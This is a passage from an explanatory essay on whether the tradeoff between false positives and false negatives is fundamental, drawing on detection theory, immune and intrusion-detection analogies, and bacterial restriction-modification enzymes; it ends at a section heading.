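# Whether the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives is fundamental in biological and cyber detection

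## The question and the terms it needs

An immune system and a computer security program both have to pick out a small number of threats from a much larger flow of harmless things. Each can make a false positive, which is attacking or blocking something harmless, or a false negative, which is letting a real threat through. Making either detector quicker to treat something as a threat usually reduces false negatives and increases false positives.

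In 2021 a group of 22 ecologists, immunologists, computer scientists and others listed seven open research questions in *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021). One question, which they left unanswered, was whether tradeoffs between false positives and false negatives are "fundamental in the biological or cyber worlds" and, if so, whether there are principles for managing them.

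### Why compare bodies with computers

Engineers have already used the comparison to build detectors. Early intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer for break-ins, matched its activity against a database of known attack patterns. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest, who later co-wrote the 2021 paper, and her colleagues built a system modelled on the immune system. It learned what the machine normally did (its "self") by recording short sequences of system calls, the requests a running program makes to open a file or write to the screen, and it reacted to unfamiliar sequences. To reduce false alarms, a later version copied a safeguard from T cells, the white blood cells that recognise infected cells. A T cell needs a second signal besides recognition before it responds.

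Engineers still work this way. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes a "cyber immune system" for military and other critical software that quickly corrects any anomaly, whether or not anyone has classified it as malicious. One of its measures is to restart a component whose health readings are abnormal, so a false alarm does little harm if the restart causes little disruption.

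The two domains are worth comparing because detection errors can be harmful in both. Most of what enters a body is harmless, such as food, and so is most of what enters a computer, such as email and software updates. Schrom and colleagues observe that fighting these harmless arrivals can do as much harm as admitting a dangerous one. Antibodies use protein that the body could have used for growth or reproduction. The molecular signals that help kill bacteria at the site of an infection can cause septic shock and death if they spread through the whole body. A security program that is too strict can stop a machine from running legitimate code.

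They then contrast the two domains. In the body, a false positive can mean autoimmunity, in which the immune system damages the body's own tissue. Autoimmunity is often harder to treat than infection, so it may make sense to use medicine to reduce false positives and then treat the infections that get through. In email, a false positive is a legitimate message that the spam filter withholds. Users rarely tolerate this, and most would rather receive some junk.

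Both examples actually favour accepting more false negatives to get fewer false positives, though for different reasons. In the 2023 journal version, Schrom and colleagues replaced the contrast with a sharper one. Spam filters still lean towards letting things through, but the managers of a server holding top-secret data may prefer several checkpoints, even though these slow down legitimate users, if they shut out every illegitimate attempt.

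There is some disagreement about whether biology or cybersecurity can better tolerate false positives. *Rethinking Cybersecurity Defense* (2026), a comparison with immunity by the security research group Stratosphere IPS, argues that the body can tolerate a significant rate of them because tissue regenerates, whereas in cybersecurity each one directly burdens operations. The difficulty of treating autoimmunity seems to conflict with this claim, but the claim probably refers to temporary damage that heals, whereas autoimmunity is a sustained attack on the body's own tissue.

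### Measuring the two errors

In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), false positives include cases where a security tool wrongly classifies benign content as malicious, and false negatives include cases where a tool fails to detect a threat it is meant to detect. Immunologists need a broader definition of "harmless" that includes the body's own uninfected cells as well as innocuous substances from outside.

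Sensitivity is the share of real threats that a detector flags, so the false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it does not flag, so the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Most detectors produce a score, such as the concentration of a protein or the number of suspicious words in a message, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

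Two more terms depend on where a detector is used. The base rate is the share of examined items that are real threats. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct.

The table shows one imaginary detector's results on 1,000 items. The first two columns differ only in the threshold. The last column keeps the low threshold but has fewer threats among the 1,000 items.

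| | Low threshold, 50 threats | High threshold, 50 threats | Low threshold, 10 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 45 | 30 | 9 |
| Threats missed (false negatives) | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 95 | 19 | 99 |
| Harmless items left alone | 855 | 931 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 32% | 61% | 8% |

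Raising the threshold removes 76 false alarms but also loses 15 detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed threat is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

In the last column, the detector and its threshold are unchanged, so sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. But precision drops from 32% to 8%, because there are fewer threats and about as many harmless items as before. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* (2014) describes the same effect in disease surveillance, using the detection of West Nile virus from neurological symptoms as its example. The threshold for action fixes sensitivity and specificity, but the chance that an alarm means a real outbreak also depends on how probable an outbreak was beforehand. A detector can therefore have low precision simply because the threat is rare.

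People find this hard to see when the figures are percentages. The psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient was to have colon cancer after a positive screening test. The physicians knew that 0.3% of the people screened have the disease, that the test detects half of those cases, and that it wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) reports that their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The right answer is about 5%, which is easy to check with counts. Of 10,000 people screened, 30 have the cancer and 15 of them test positive. About 299 of the 9,970 healthy people also test positive, so 15 of the 314 positives are real. When another 24 physicians received the information as counts, 16 found the right answer.

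Comparing detectors requires looking at more than one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. At one end, the threshold is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, so the detector makes no false positives but misses every threat. At the other end, the threshold is so low that everything sets it off. Random guessing gives the straight diagonal between these ends, and a perfect detector would reach the top left corner, where it detects every threat with no false positives.

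The first two columns of the table are two points on one such curve. A detector that found 45 of the 50 threats with only 19 false alarms would be better than either. Adjusting the old detector's threshold would not produce this result, which lies on a higher curve.

Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021) applied this picture to immunity in *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history and parasite epidemiology*. In their model, benign and pathogenic signals form two overlapping distributions, and the immune system responds to signals beyond a threshold. The shape of the curve depends on how much the signals of host and parasite overlap and on how finely the host can tell molecules apart. The point on the curve that would make a population grow fastest varied considerably with the breeding pattern and with how the risk of infection changed with age. When the risk fell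 from 0.6 to 0.2 at the age of first reproduction, the breeding pattern with the most offspring late in life favoured the most specific immunity of the five patterns compared. When the risk rose from 0.2 to 0.6 instead, the same pattern favoured the least specific.

So there is no single best threshold even for a fixed curve. The curve was an assumption of the model, with one parameter to set its shape. From the results we can infer where a host should sit on a given tradeoff, but not whether evolution could have found a better curve.

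### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Someone who calls the tradeoff fundamental might be making any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim, called the threshold claim here, is that moving the threshold of a given detector trades one error for the other. Every item that sets off the alarm at a high threshold also sets it off at a lower one, so lowering the threshold can only add alarms, whether correct or false. Moving the threshold can therefore never reduce both errors. It can leave one unchanged if only harmful or only harmless items score in the range it crosses, and it leaves both unchanged if no items do. Schrom and colleagues note that adding checkpoints that can each block an item has a similar effect, because every extra layer is another chance to stop an item, harmful or not.

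Much of what textbooks and reviews say about the tradeoff is the threshold claim. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) describes sensitivity and specificity as "inversely related". This is true of one test at different thresholds but not of all tests, since a better test can beat a worse one on both measures. There is some evidence of the tradeoff within a single test in biology. Downie and colleagues cite a finding that stronger reactivity to foreign molecules goes with stronger reactivity to the body's own, as expected if the threshold varies and the curve stays fixed.

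A stronger claim, the evidence claim, is that no detector using the same evidence can beat a certain curve. Some threats and some harmless things look exactly alike in whatever the detector observes, so no rule for reading the observations can separate them. The claim leaves open whether different evidence would allow a better curve. For example, Schrom and colleagues mention that a filter may detect spam more readily from the sender's network address, location or time of sending than from the words of the message. The best possible curve for a filter that uses both the words and where the message came from is at least as high as the best possible curve for one that uses only the words.

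It is often unclear whether a limit comes from the evidence or from the instrument. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020) explains that many diagnostic tests cannot be both very sensitive and very specific "for technical reasons". The instrument might measure a protein too crudely, or sick and healthy people might have the same level of that protein. A better instrument would help only in the first case, though a test for a different protein might work in the second.

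The absolute claim, which is stronger than both, is that no detector of any kind, with any evidence and any resources, can make both errors negligible. "Negligible" has to mean small relative to the number of items and the harm an error causes. If one item in a million is a threat, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms for every real threat. Schrom and colleagues remark that a 1% chance of receiving a spam email may be acceptable, but a 1% chance of a compromised control system in a nuclear reactor is not.

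Adversaries make the absolute claim more plausible because they can work to remove whatever difference the defender relies on. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid their code in a genuine update to network management software, which customers installed because they trusted the supplier. The intruders then used a modified version of a tool with which security experts test their own systems. Stratosphere IPS argue that the two domains differ in this respect, because many immune defences rely on physical and biochemical differences between host cells and pathogens, whereas attackers and defenders of computers work in the same computational medium. If that is right, the absolute claim could be true of computers but not of bodies.

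The three claims also need different kinds of support. One working detector with negligible rates of both false positives and false negatives would refute the absolute claim for its domain, but no number of failed detectors could prove it, since the next one might use better evidence. The evidence from bacteria, T cells, mammograms, networks, malware and AI-written text therefore needs testing against each claim separately.

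Schrom and colleagues seem to have meant something weaker than the absolute claim. In 2021 they wrote that reducing false positives "often" increases false negatives, and they wrote of "breaking" the tradeoff. In the 2023 version they stopped asking whether the tradeoff is fundamental and asked which algorithms can reduce both errors at once, which assumes that some can. That assumption is compatible with the evidence claim, because a detector can move to a higher curve even if there is a highest possible curve.

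They suggested three remedies in 2021. The first is learning, in which individual computers or public-health offices keep updating their profile of expected attacks. The second is majority voting among detectors, which might block false positives while keeping sensitivity. The third is to quarantine a suspect, test it and let it in if it proves harmless. In 2023 Schrom and colleagues retained the first two remedies, with T cells as the model for both, and left out quarantine.

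## What mathematics and physics say about any detector

The evidence claim, that no detector can beat a certain curve on given evidence, has been proved. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which rule makes the fewest errors of one kind for a given rate of the other. They were studying how a researcher decides from a sample whether to reject a hypothesis, and detection has the same form. If the hypothesis is "this item is harmless", rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, and accepting it when it is false is a false negative. Neyman and Pearson wrote that "these two sources of error can rarely be eliminated completely", and they let the investigator decide which error to avoid more.

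### The highest possible curve

Suppose a spam filter sees only enough to sort each message into one of four groups. The shares in this table are invented.

| What the filter sees | Share of all spam | Share of all legitimate email | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a blacklisted site | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| An unknown sender and an ordinary link | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| An unknown sender and no link | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
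| A known sender | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |

The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third. A filter that flags only the first group catches 50% of the spam with a false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging the second group too raises these rates to 80% and 10%, and adding the third raises them to 95% and 40%. Each pair of rates is a point on the filter's ROC curve, and straight lines join the points because the filter can flag part of a group at random. For example, to keep the false-positive rate to 5%, it can flag the whole first group and a random four-ninths of the second, which catches 63% of the spam.

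No other filter using the same four groups catches more spam with the same number of false positives. For example, a filter could flag the first group, skip the second, and flag a random 30% of the third, which produces as many false positives as flagging the second group would. This adds 4.5% of the spam, compared with 30% from the second group.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma is the general form of this result. For any limit on the false-positive rate, the most sensitive detector flags the observations with the highest likelihood ratios, going down the ranking until it reaches the limit. The proof compares this detector with any rival that has the same false-positive rate:

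1. Set aside the observations that both detectors flag, since these add equally to both.
2. This leaves some observations that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags and some that only the rival flags. The two sets contain equal shares of the harmless items, because the false-positive rates are equal.
3. Every observation that only the likelihood-ratio detector flags has a ratio at or above its cutoff. If the cutoff is 3, this set contains a share of the threats at least three times its share of the harmless items.
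4. Every observation that only the rival flags has a ratio at or below the cutoff, so that set contains a share of the threats at most three times its share of the harmless items.
5. The likelihood-ratio detector therefore catches at least as many threats as the rival.

Applying the argument to every possible limit on false positives gives a curve that no detector using the same evidence can get above at any point.

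A detector reaches this curve if it ranks items in the same order as their likelihood ratios would, even if it never calculates those ratios. Many detectors don't rank items this way, so they could be improved without any new evidence. Neyman and Pearson gave an example with five measurements from a source whose average was known, where the task was to test whether the source had become more variable. The best test measured the spread around the known average. Another test used the ordinary sample variance, which measures spread around the sample's own average and so makes no use of the known one. Both tests used the same five measurements and had a false-positive rate of 1%. When the standard deviation had doubled, the best test missed the change 42% of the time and the other test missed it 49% of the time. When it had tripled, they missed it 11% and 17% of the time.

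### A floor under the two errors

The lemma identifies the best detector but doesn't give its error rates. The total variation distance between the threats and the harmless items is the largest possible difference between the share of threats a rule flags and the share of harmless items it flags. The false positive and false negative rates of any rule therefore add up to at least one minus this distance.

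The derivation is short. Since the false-negative rate is one minus the share of threats flagged, the two error rates add up to one minus the gap between the share of threats and the share of harmless items that the detector flags. That gap can't be larger than the total variation distance. So, for every detector:

false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) include a proof that flagging every observation at least as probable for a threat as for a harmless item reaches this floor. The floor equals the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each observation. In the email table, the smaller shares are 1%, 9%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 30%. Flagging the first two groups reaches this floor, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives.

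If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. A detector that flags 5% of the harmless items then catches 5% of the threats, which is no better than flagging items at random.

If the distributions partly overlap, some error is unavoidable. The false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least a minimum set by the overlap, so at least one of them must be half that minimum or more.

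If the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the floor is zero. A detector that flags exactly the observations a threat can produce makes no errors of either kind, so there is no tradeoff.

Partial overlap can also allow certainty in one direction. Neyman and Pearson mention the question of whether a bag contains a black ball. Drawing a black ball proves that it does, but drawing only white ones leaves the question open. A detector that raises an alarm only when a black ball is drawn never makes a false positive, though it may wrongly clear some bags.

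The floor is a cruder limit than the full curve because it covers only the sum of the errors. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) calls it a "rough constraint" and uses the full curve instead. Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that an outsider can't tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. The outsider is a detector, and the noise ensures that the outsider's best curve is poor.

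Dong and colleagues also give a lemma that processing evidence after its collection can't make the two classes easier to tell apart. Summarising a message, scoring it or passing it through a larger model can preserve or reduce the difference between spam and legitimate email, but can't increase it. If one detector outperforms another on the same evidence, it is because it loses less of that difference.

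### An example with two normal distributions

Suppose a detector takes one reading from each item. Readings from harmless items and readings from threats each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same standard deviation. The average reading is 0 for harmless items and 2 standard deviations higher for threats.

In this case a higher reading always means a higher likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the reading is the best possible rule. With the threshold at the midpoint, 1, about 16% of the harmless items score above it and about 16% of the threats score below it. The two error rates add up to the floor of 32%. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) derives a formula for the distance between two such distributions, which similar work on privacy also uses. If the distributions are μ standard deviations apart, the distance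 is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. For μ = 2 the distance is 0.68.

Many users of a detector can't accept 16% false positives. Lowering the rate to 1% means raising the threshold to 2.33, which is above the average threat's reading, so the detector misses about 63% of the threats. The floor implies only that it must miss at least 31%, so the full curve is much more informative here. A reading at this threshold is 14 times more probable for a threat than for a harmless item. That ratio is also the slope of the curve at this point, so raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would catch another 1.4% of the threats.

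If the detector averages nine independent readings from each item, random variation partly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average is a third that of a single reading. The two classes are still 2 units apart, but that is now six standard deviations instead of two. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of readings.

| Independent readings | Distance between classes, in standard deviations | Each error at the midpoint | False negatives when false positives are 1% |
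|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 63% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.003% | less than 0.000001% |

The tradeoff still exists with nine readings. If threats are so rare that the false-positive rate can't exceed one in a million, the detector misses about 11% of them with nine readings and 99.7% with one.

### Why independent evidence helps so quickly

The likelihood ratio of several independent readings is the product of their individual likelihood ratios. As the number of readings increases, this product tends to grow exponentially for a threat and shrink exponentially for a harmless item.

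This makes the overlap between the classes shrink exponentially too. Each observation has one probability under each class, and the smaller of the two is never greater than the square root of their product. The overlap is therefore at most the sum of these square roots over all possible observations. This sum is below 1 unless the two distributions are identical, and the sums for independent readings multiply together. In the example, the sum is 0.61 for one reading, so for nine readings the two errors of the best detector add up to at most 0.61 to the ninth power, or 1.1%. Their actual total is 0.27%.

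The Chernoff bound sharpens this argument by replacing the square root with whichever weighting of the two probabilities gives the lowest limit. The resulting rate of decline is called the Chernoff information, and according to *Applications of Information Theory* (2016), no test can make the overall probability of error fall at a faster exponential rate. In the example the rate is 0.5 per reading, so every two extra readings divide both midpoint errors by about 2.7.

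Stein's lemma covers the case where the false-positive rate stays fixed and only false negatives need to fall. As a detector takes more readings, its false-negative rate can fall exponentially, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over harmless items, of the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is for a harmless item than for a threat. To limit false positives, the detector has to clear the sequences of readings that harmless items typically produce. Threats sometimes produce those sequences too, and the divergence measures how quickly this becomes rarer as the sequences get longer. *Finite-Length Bounds on Hypothesis Testing Subject to Vanishing Type I Error Restrictions* (2021) notes that this rate of decline is the same for any fixed false-positive rate.

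In the example this rate is 2 per reading, four times the Chernoff rate. It applies to long sequences and can be far off for short ones. With nine readings, a rate of 2 would give about 1.5 false negatives per 100 million threats, but the real figure is about 1 in 8,000, because keeping false positives at 1% moves the threshold part of the way toward the threat class.

The tradeoff also applies to these rates. According to the same 2021 paper, if false positives must also fall exponentially, false negatives have to fall more slowly than Stein's rate. With the threshold at the midpoint in the example, both errors fall at a rate of 0.5. Moving the threshold to a quarter of the way from the harmless average to the threat average raises the rate for false negatives to 1.125 and lowers the rate for false positives to 0.125. More evidence can therefore make both errors too small to matter, although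 the tradeoff remains.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Taking nine readings from every item is wasteful because some items are obvious after two. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that avoids this waste and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each reading, the detector updates the likelihood ratio. It flags the item if the ratio passes an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

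The user's desired error rates set the limits. The upper limit is approximately the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and the lower limit is approximately the false-negative rate divided by the specificity. Matching the nine-reading detector's 0.13% error rates requires limits of about 740 and 1/740. Each reading from a threat adds 2, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 740 is 6.6. Detecting a threat therefore takes about four readings on average, more than 6.6 / 2 because the last reading usually goes past the limit.

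Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whether the item is a threat or harmless. The saving is in the average time, and a few ambiguous items can take much longer than nine readings. The test also doesn't help a detector that has to meet a deadline. *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (2026) proves, for a closely related family of sequential tests, that a test's false-negative rate at any fixed time is at least as high as that of the best test designed for that time.

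### What the good news depends on

The limit on how low both error rates can be at once holds for whatever distributions the threats and harmless items have, even if nobody knows them. Extra readings reduce the errors rapidly only if the readings are independent, the detector knows both distributions, the opponent does not adapt, and there is time to wait for more readings.

Independence matters most for detectors that examine the same item repeatedly. If any two readings of an item in the example have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because some harmless items look odd every time, the midpoint errors after nine readings are about 4% each instead of 0.13%. Even an unlimited number of readings can't bring them below 2.3%, because averaging doesn't remove the variation that the readings share. Majority voting among detectors, one of the remedies that Schrom and colleagues proposed, has the same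 problem, because detectors that make the same mistakes add little to each other.

Finding the best rule requires known distributions because the rule depends on what the threats look like. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule for detecting an increase in an average differs from the best rule for detecting a decrease, so no single rule is best for both. If threats in the example could lie either 2 above or 2 below the harmless average, a detector would have to watch both ends. With total false positives kept at 1%, it would miss 72% of the threats instead of 63%. A detector that learns the distributions from a limited number of examples faces a similar loss.

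An opponent who adapts can change the distribution of threats. If attackers in the example reduce the difference from 2 to 0.5, the two errors of a single-reading detector add up to at least 80%. The defender would need 144 independent readings to recover the accuracy that nine gave before, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Differential privacy relies on the same effect by adding noise to statistics. Dong and colleagues consider a separation of 0.5 reasonably private, but a separation of 6 gives almost no protection, since an outsider could then get both errors down to about 0.1%. Attackers don't always have as much freedom to reduce the difference, since disguising an attack may also make it less effective.

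When a threat does damage during the wait, a detector has limited time, and so can get only a limited number of independent readings. Aquino, Wingreen and Endres (2015), in *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?*, reviewed work on how accurately a cell can measure the concentration of a chemical, a question that the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell raised in 1977. A cell that counts the molecules around it gets a new independent measurement only after diffusion has replaced those molecules, so counting more often doesn't help. Measurements are also less independent when a molecule leaves a receptor and binds to it again. Memory can replace some of the waiting. In one of their calculations, combining a new measurement with an equally accurate earlier estimate halves the variance, though memory is useless if the surroundings change quickly and unpredictably. Quarantine, another remedy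 from Schrom and colleagues, gains time by keeping a suspect where it can do no harm while the detector gathers more evidence.

### A limit from physics

A detector is also a physical device, such as a receptor on a cell or a circuit in a computer, and its state must change in response to what it examines. *Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) derives a minimum error from the amount of this physical activity.

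The model is a continuous-time Markov process, a device that jumps at random between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The jump rates differ between threats and harmless items but don't change over time. The device starts in the same state for both, and after a set time a rule classifies the item by the state the device has reached. Threats and harmless items are equally common in the model, so the error is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

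The bound depends on a quantity x. To calculate it, add the rate of jumps at the start for a harmless item to the rate at the start for a threat, and multiply by the time available. If the overall rates of jumping stay steady, x is the expected number of jumps for the two classes combined. The bound is:

error ≥ ½ × (1 − √(1 − e^(−x)))

The minimum error is 50%, the same as guessing, when the combined expected count of jumps is zero. It falls to about 10% at an expected count of one, about 0.2% at five, and about 0.001% at ten.

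The reason is clearest with two copies of the device, one examining a threat and the other a harmless item. If neither copy jumps, both are still in the starting state, and no rule can tell from their states which one examined the threat. With steady rates, the probability that neither jumps is e^(−x). Hasegawa uses the probability that both copies end in the same state to limit the total variation distance, which in turn limits the error.

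A second bound in the same paper uses entropy production, which measures how irreversible the process is and includes the heat it gives off. If entropy production is zero, the error is again 50%. Aquino and colleagues make the related point that a cell can bind a molecule without using energy, but needs energy to average over time because it has to erase old records.

Hasegawa tested the bounds on simulated devices with randomly chosen jump rates, and no device violated them. The entropy bound was the loosest of those compared. In a test that used the history of jumps instead of the final state, the activity bound came closest to the actual error for the smallest devices, which had two states.

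This limit is not a serious obstacle for most detectors. Once more than a few jumps are expected, each additional one divides the minimum error by about 2.7, so a device with a few dozen jumps could in principle make almost no errors. The limit matters for very small or very fast detectors, such as a single receptor that must decide after a few chemical reactions. The receptor's real error may still be much higher than the limit, which assumes nothing about how different the two classes are.

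### What evidence could be gathered

All these results, including Hasegawa's, limit what a detector can do with the evidence and activity it has, but not what evidence someone could collect. The processing lemma guarantees that more evidence can't hurt the best detector, because ignoring a measurement is one way of processing it. If the detector in the example added a second measurement, independent of the first and equally good at separating the classes, its midpoint errors would fall from 16% to 8%.

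The mathematics therefore proves the evidence claim for every detector but leaves the absolute claim open. Proving the absolute claim for bodies or computers would require showing that threats and harmless items overlap in everything a detector could measure in the time available, perhaps because an opponent can imitate any harmless feature. Undecidability, a limit on what one program can work out about another, is a different obstacle because it can apply even when the detector can examine the entire program.

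## Bacteria that must cut viral DNA and spare their own

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria by injecting their DNA, and most infections kill the cell unless it destroys that DNA first. To do this safely, the cell must distinguish phage DNA from its own. Any short sequence found in a phage probably occurs somewhere in the cell's DNA too, so a defense that cut at every such sequence would probably cut the cell's DNA as well.

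Nearly all bacteria protect their own DNA by marking it. Their restriction-modification systems use two enzymes that recognise the same short sequence. The modification enzyme attaches a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to that sequence. The restriction enzyme cuts the sequence if the methyl group is missing. EcoRI, a well-studied system from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, recognises the sequence GAATTC. Biologists call each occurrence of such a sequence a restriction site.

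The system still makes both kinds of error, because the modification enzyme marks viral DNA as well as the cell's own. The false negative is phage escape, in which the modification enzyme marks every site on a phage's DNA before the restriction enzyme cuts one, and the phage survives. *Molecular noise of innate immunity shapes bacteria-phage ecologies* (Ruess, Pleška and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual probability of escape between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million. The false positive is self-restriction, in which the restriction enzyme cuts one of the cell's own sites before the modification enzyme has marked it.

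A phage that escapes restriction can harm far more than the cell it infects. Gurney, Pleška and Levin (2019) explain in *Why put up with immunity when there is resistance* that the offspring of an escaped phage carry the cell's own marks. The restriction enzyme cannot distinguish their DNA from the cell's, so they can replicate freely in every bacterium with the same system.

### A race at every site

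Ruess and colleagues model phage escape as a race. At each site on the phage's DNA, the modification enzyme acts at a rate m and the restriction enzyme at a rate r. The chance that marking comes first is m/(r + m). The phage escapes only if marking comes first at all of its N sites, so:

probability of phage escape = (m/(r + m))^N

If a site is marked at rate m = 0.05 per minute and cut at rate r = 0.1 per minute, marking comes first one time in three. A phage with five sites escapes with probability (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. Each extra site divides that probability by three, just as each additional independent reading reduces a detector's error rate by some factor.

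The formula depends on the sites being independent. Pleška (2017), in *Biology of restriction-modification systems at the single-cell and population level*, tested this with phage λ, which has five EcoRI sites. He changed one letter in some of the sites, so the enzymes no longer recognised them, and counted how many phages could still infect bacteria with EcoRI. The unaltered phage escaped about once in 106,000 infections. Removing any one of four sites made escape 12 to 14 times more likely, and removing the fifth made it 3.6 times more likely. When he removed two sites, their separate effects multiplied, with no significant interaction between any pair. The phage with no working sites infected bacteria with EcoRI as easily as bacteria without it.

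This also rules out the explanation that phages escaped because a few bacteria happened to have weak defences, since the number of sites would then have made little difference.

Phages therefore benefit from losing recognition sites. Many phage genomes contain fewer sites than expected by chance, and some contain none. EcoRI has no site to cut in a phage genome without the sequence GAATTC, so changing the rates of the two enzymes would not help. A system that recognises a different sequence could still detect the phage.

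### Why both errors could vanish

The cell's own sites are at risk because copying DNA dilutes the marks. DNA has two strands, and a fully marked site has a methyl group on each. When the cell copies its DNA, each old strand pairs with a new, unmarked one, so every site is left with one mark. Usually the modification enzyme soon adds the other. If it doesn't do so before the next round of copying, one of the two copies of the site has no marks, and the restriction enzyme can cut it.

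Faster marking protects the cell's DNA but also helps phages escape. Even so, Ruess and colleagues found that in their model both errors can approach zero together if both enzymes become more active and cutting speeds up more than marking.

The reason is visible in an approximation to their equations that holds when marking is much faster than copying. If λ is the rate at which the cell replicates, then for each site:

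rate of self-restriction ≈ (λ²/2m) × r/(r + m)

A site loses both marks at a rate of λ²/2m, and r/(r + m) is the chance that the restriction enzyme then acts before the modification enzyme does. That chance can't exceed 1, so the rate of self-restriction can't exceed λ²/2m, however fast the cutting. Faster marking can make this limit arbitrarily small. Phage escape depends only on the ratio of r to m, so it also shrinks if r grows faster than m.

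The table applies the two formulas to a cell that doubles every 41 minutes and has 599 EcoRI sites, the number in a common laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The phage has five sites. Ruess and colleagues inferred the activities in the top row and the enzyme burden used in the last column for *E. coli* with EcoRI, assuming that evolution has produced the best balance.

| Cutting rate per minute | Marking rate per minute | Phage escape | Cells that cut their own DNA, per doubling | Growth lost to making enzymes |
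|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 150 | 1 in 59,000 | 2.1% | 3% |
| 2,400 | 200 | 1 in 370,000 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 12,000 | 150 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 2.3% | 26% |
| 120,000 | 1,500 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 0.2% | more than 100% |

Both errors are lower in the second row than in the top row, but the cell grows more slowly. With ten times the original cutting rate and no change in marking, self-restriction barely rises, because the restriction enzyme already reaches most unmarked sites first. The bottom row has the lowest errors, but a cell that made so much enzyme couldn't grow.

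All this depends on a site being vulnerable only after it loses both marks. If copying removed both marks at once, a newly copied site in the cell would look exactly like a site on a phage, and the same race would decide the fate of both. The restriction enzyme would cut the cell's site with probability r/(r + m), and the phage's site would survive with probability m/(r + m). These two error rates always add up to 1, the lowest sum a detector can achieve when its two classes are identical. Ruess and colleagues point out that the tradeoff would also return if the restriction enzyme could cut sites that still had one mark.

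At least one family of restriction enzymes comes close to that. *Base-excision restriction enzymes* (Kojima and Kobayashi, 2023) describes PabI, which removes a base from its target sequence instead of cutting the strand directly. PabI still attacks the unmarked strand when only the other strand has a methyl group, and it is toxic to *E. coli*. In *Helicobacter*, a group of bacteria that carry related enzymes, the target sequence is much rarer than expected and mutations have often disabled the enzyme's gene. This fits the model, though PabI may be toxic for another reason, since the breaks it causes are unusually hard for cells to repair.

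### What the enzymes cost

Once both errors can shrink together, the remaining tradeoff is between protection and growth. Ruess and colleagues measured protection by how much a bacterial population can grow before the first phage escapes. They looked for the settings where improving either protection or growth would reduce the other. At every such setting, the cell lost as much growth to making enzymes as to cutting its own DNA. If one loss were larger, the cell could adjust its enzyme levels and lose less growth overall.

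A cell can also carry several systems that recognise different sequences, and a phage then has to escape all of them. In the model, a single system was best for fast growth and several were best for reaching a large population. *E. coli* with EcoRI was at the boundary between one system and two, and carrying as many as six would have slowed its growth only slightly.

These results show what bacteria should do if defence against phages has shaped their enzymes, which is uncertain. Restriction-modification genes can also spread because cells that lose them tend to die. Kojima and Kobayashi explain that when a cell loses the pair of genes, its descendants lose their marks while some restriction enzyme remains, and that enzyme kills them. Genes that persist this way needn't produce enzymes with the activities that suit the cell best. Ruess and colleagues present their numbers for *E. coli* as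 a demonstration of the method. They treated the enzymes' burden on the cell as an unknown, because experiments had detected a burden only in cells forced to make extra modification enzyme.

Even a good system may only delay the phages. In one version of their model, phages eventually took over however efficient the enzymes were. The delay helps because some bacteria may meanwhile mutate so that phages can't infect them at all, for instance by losing the surface molecule the phage attaches to. Gurney and colleagues simulated 10 million protected bacteria and 100,000 phages per millilitre, with an escape probability of 1 in 100,000. In about half of the runs, no phage escaped. In most of the others, the escaped phages spread, and then these resistant mutants took over.

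### Self-restriction in living cells

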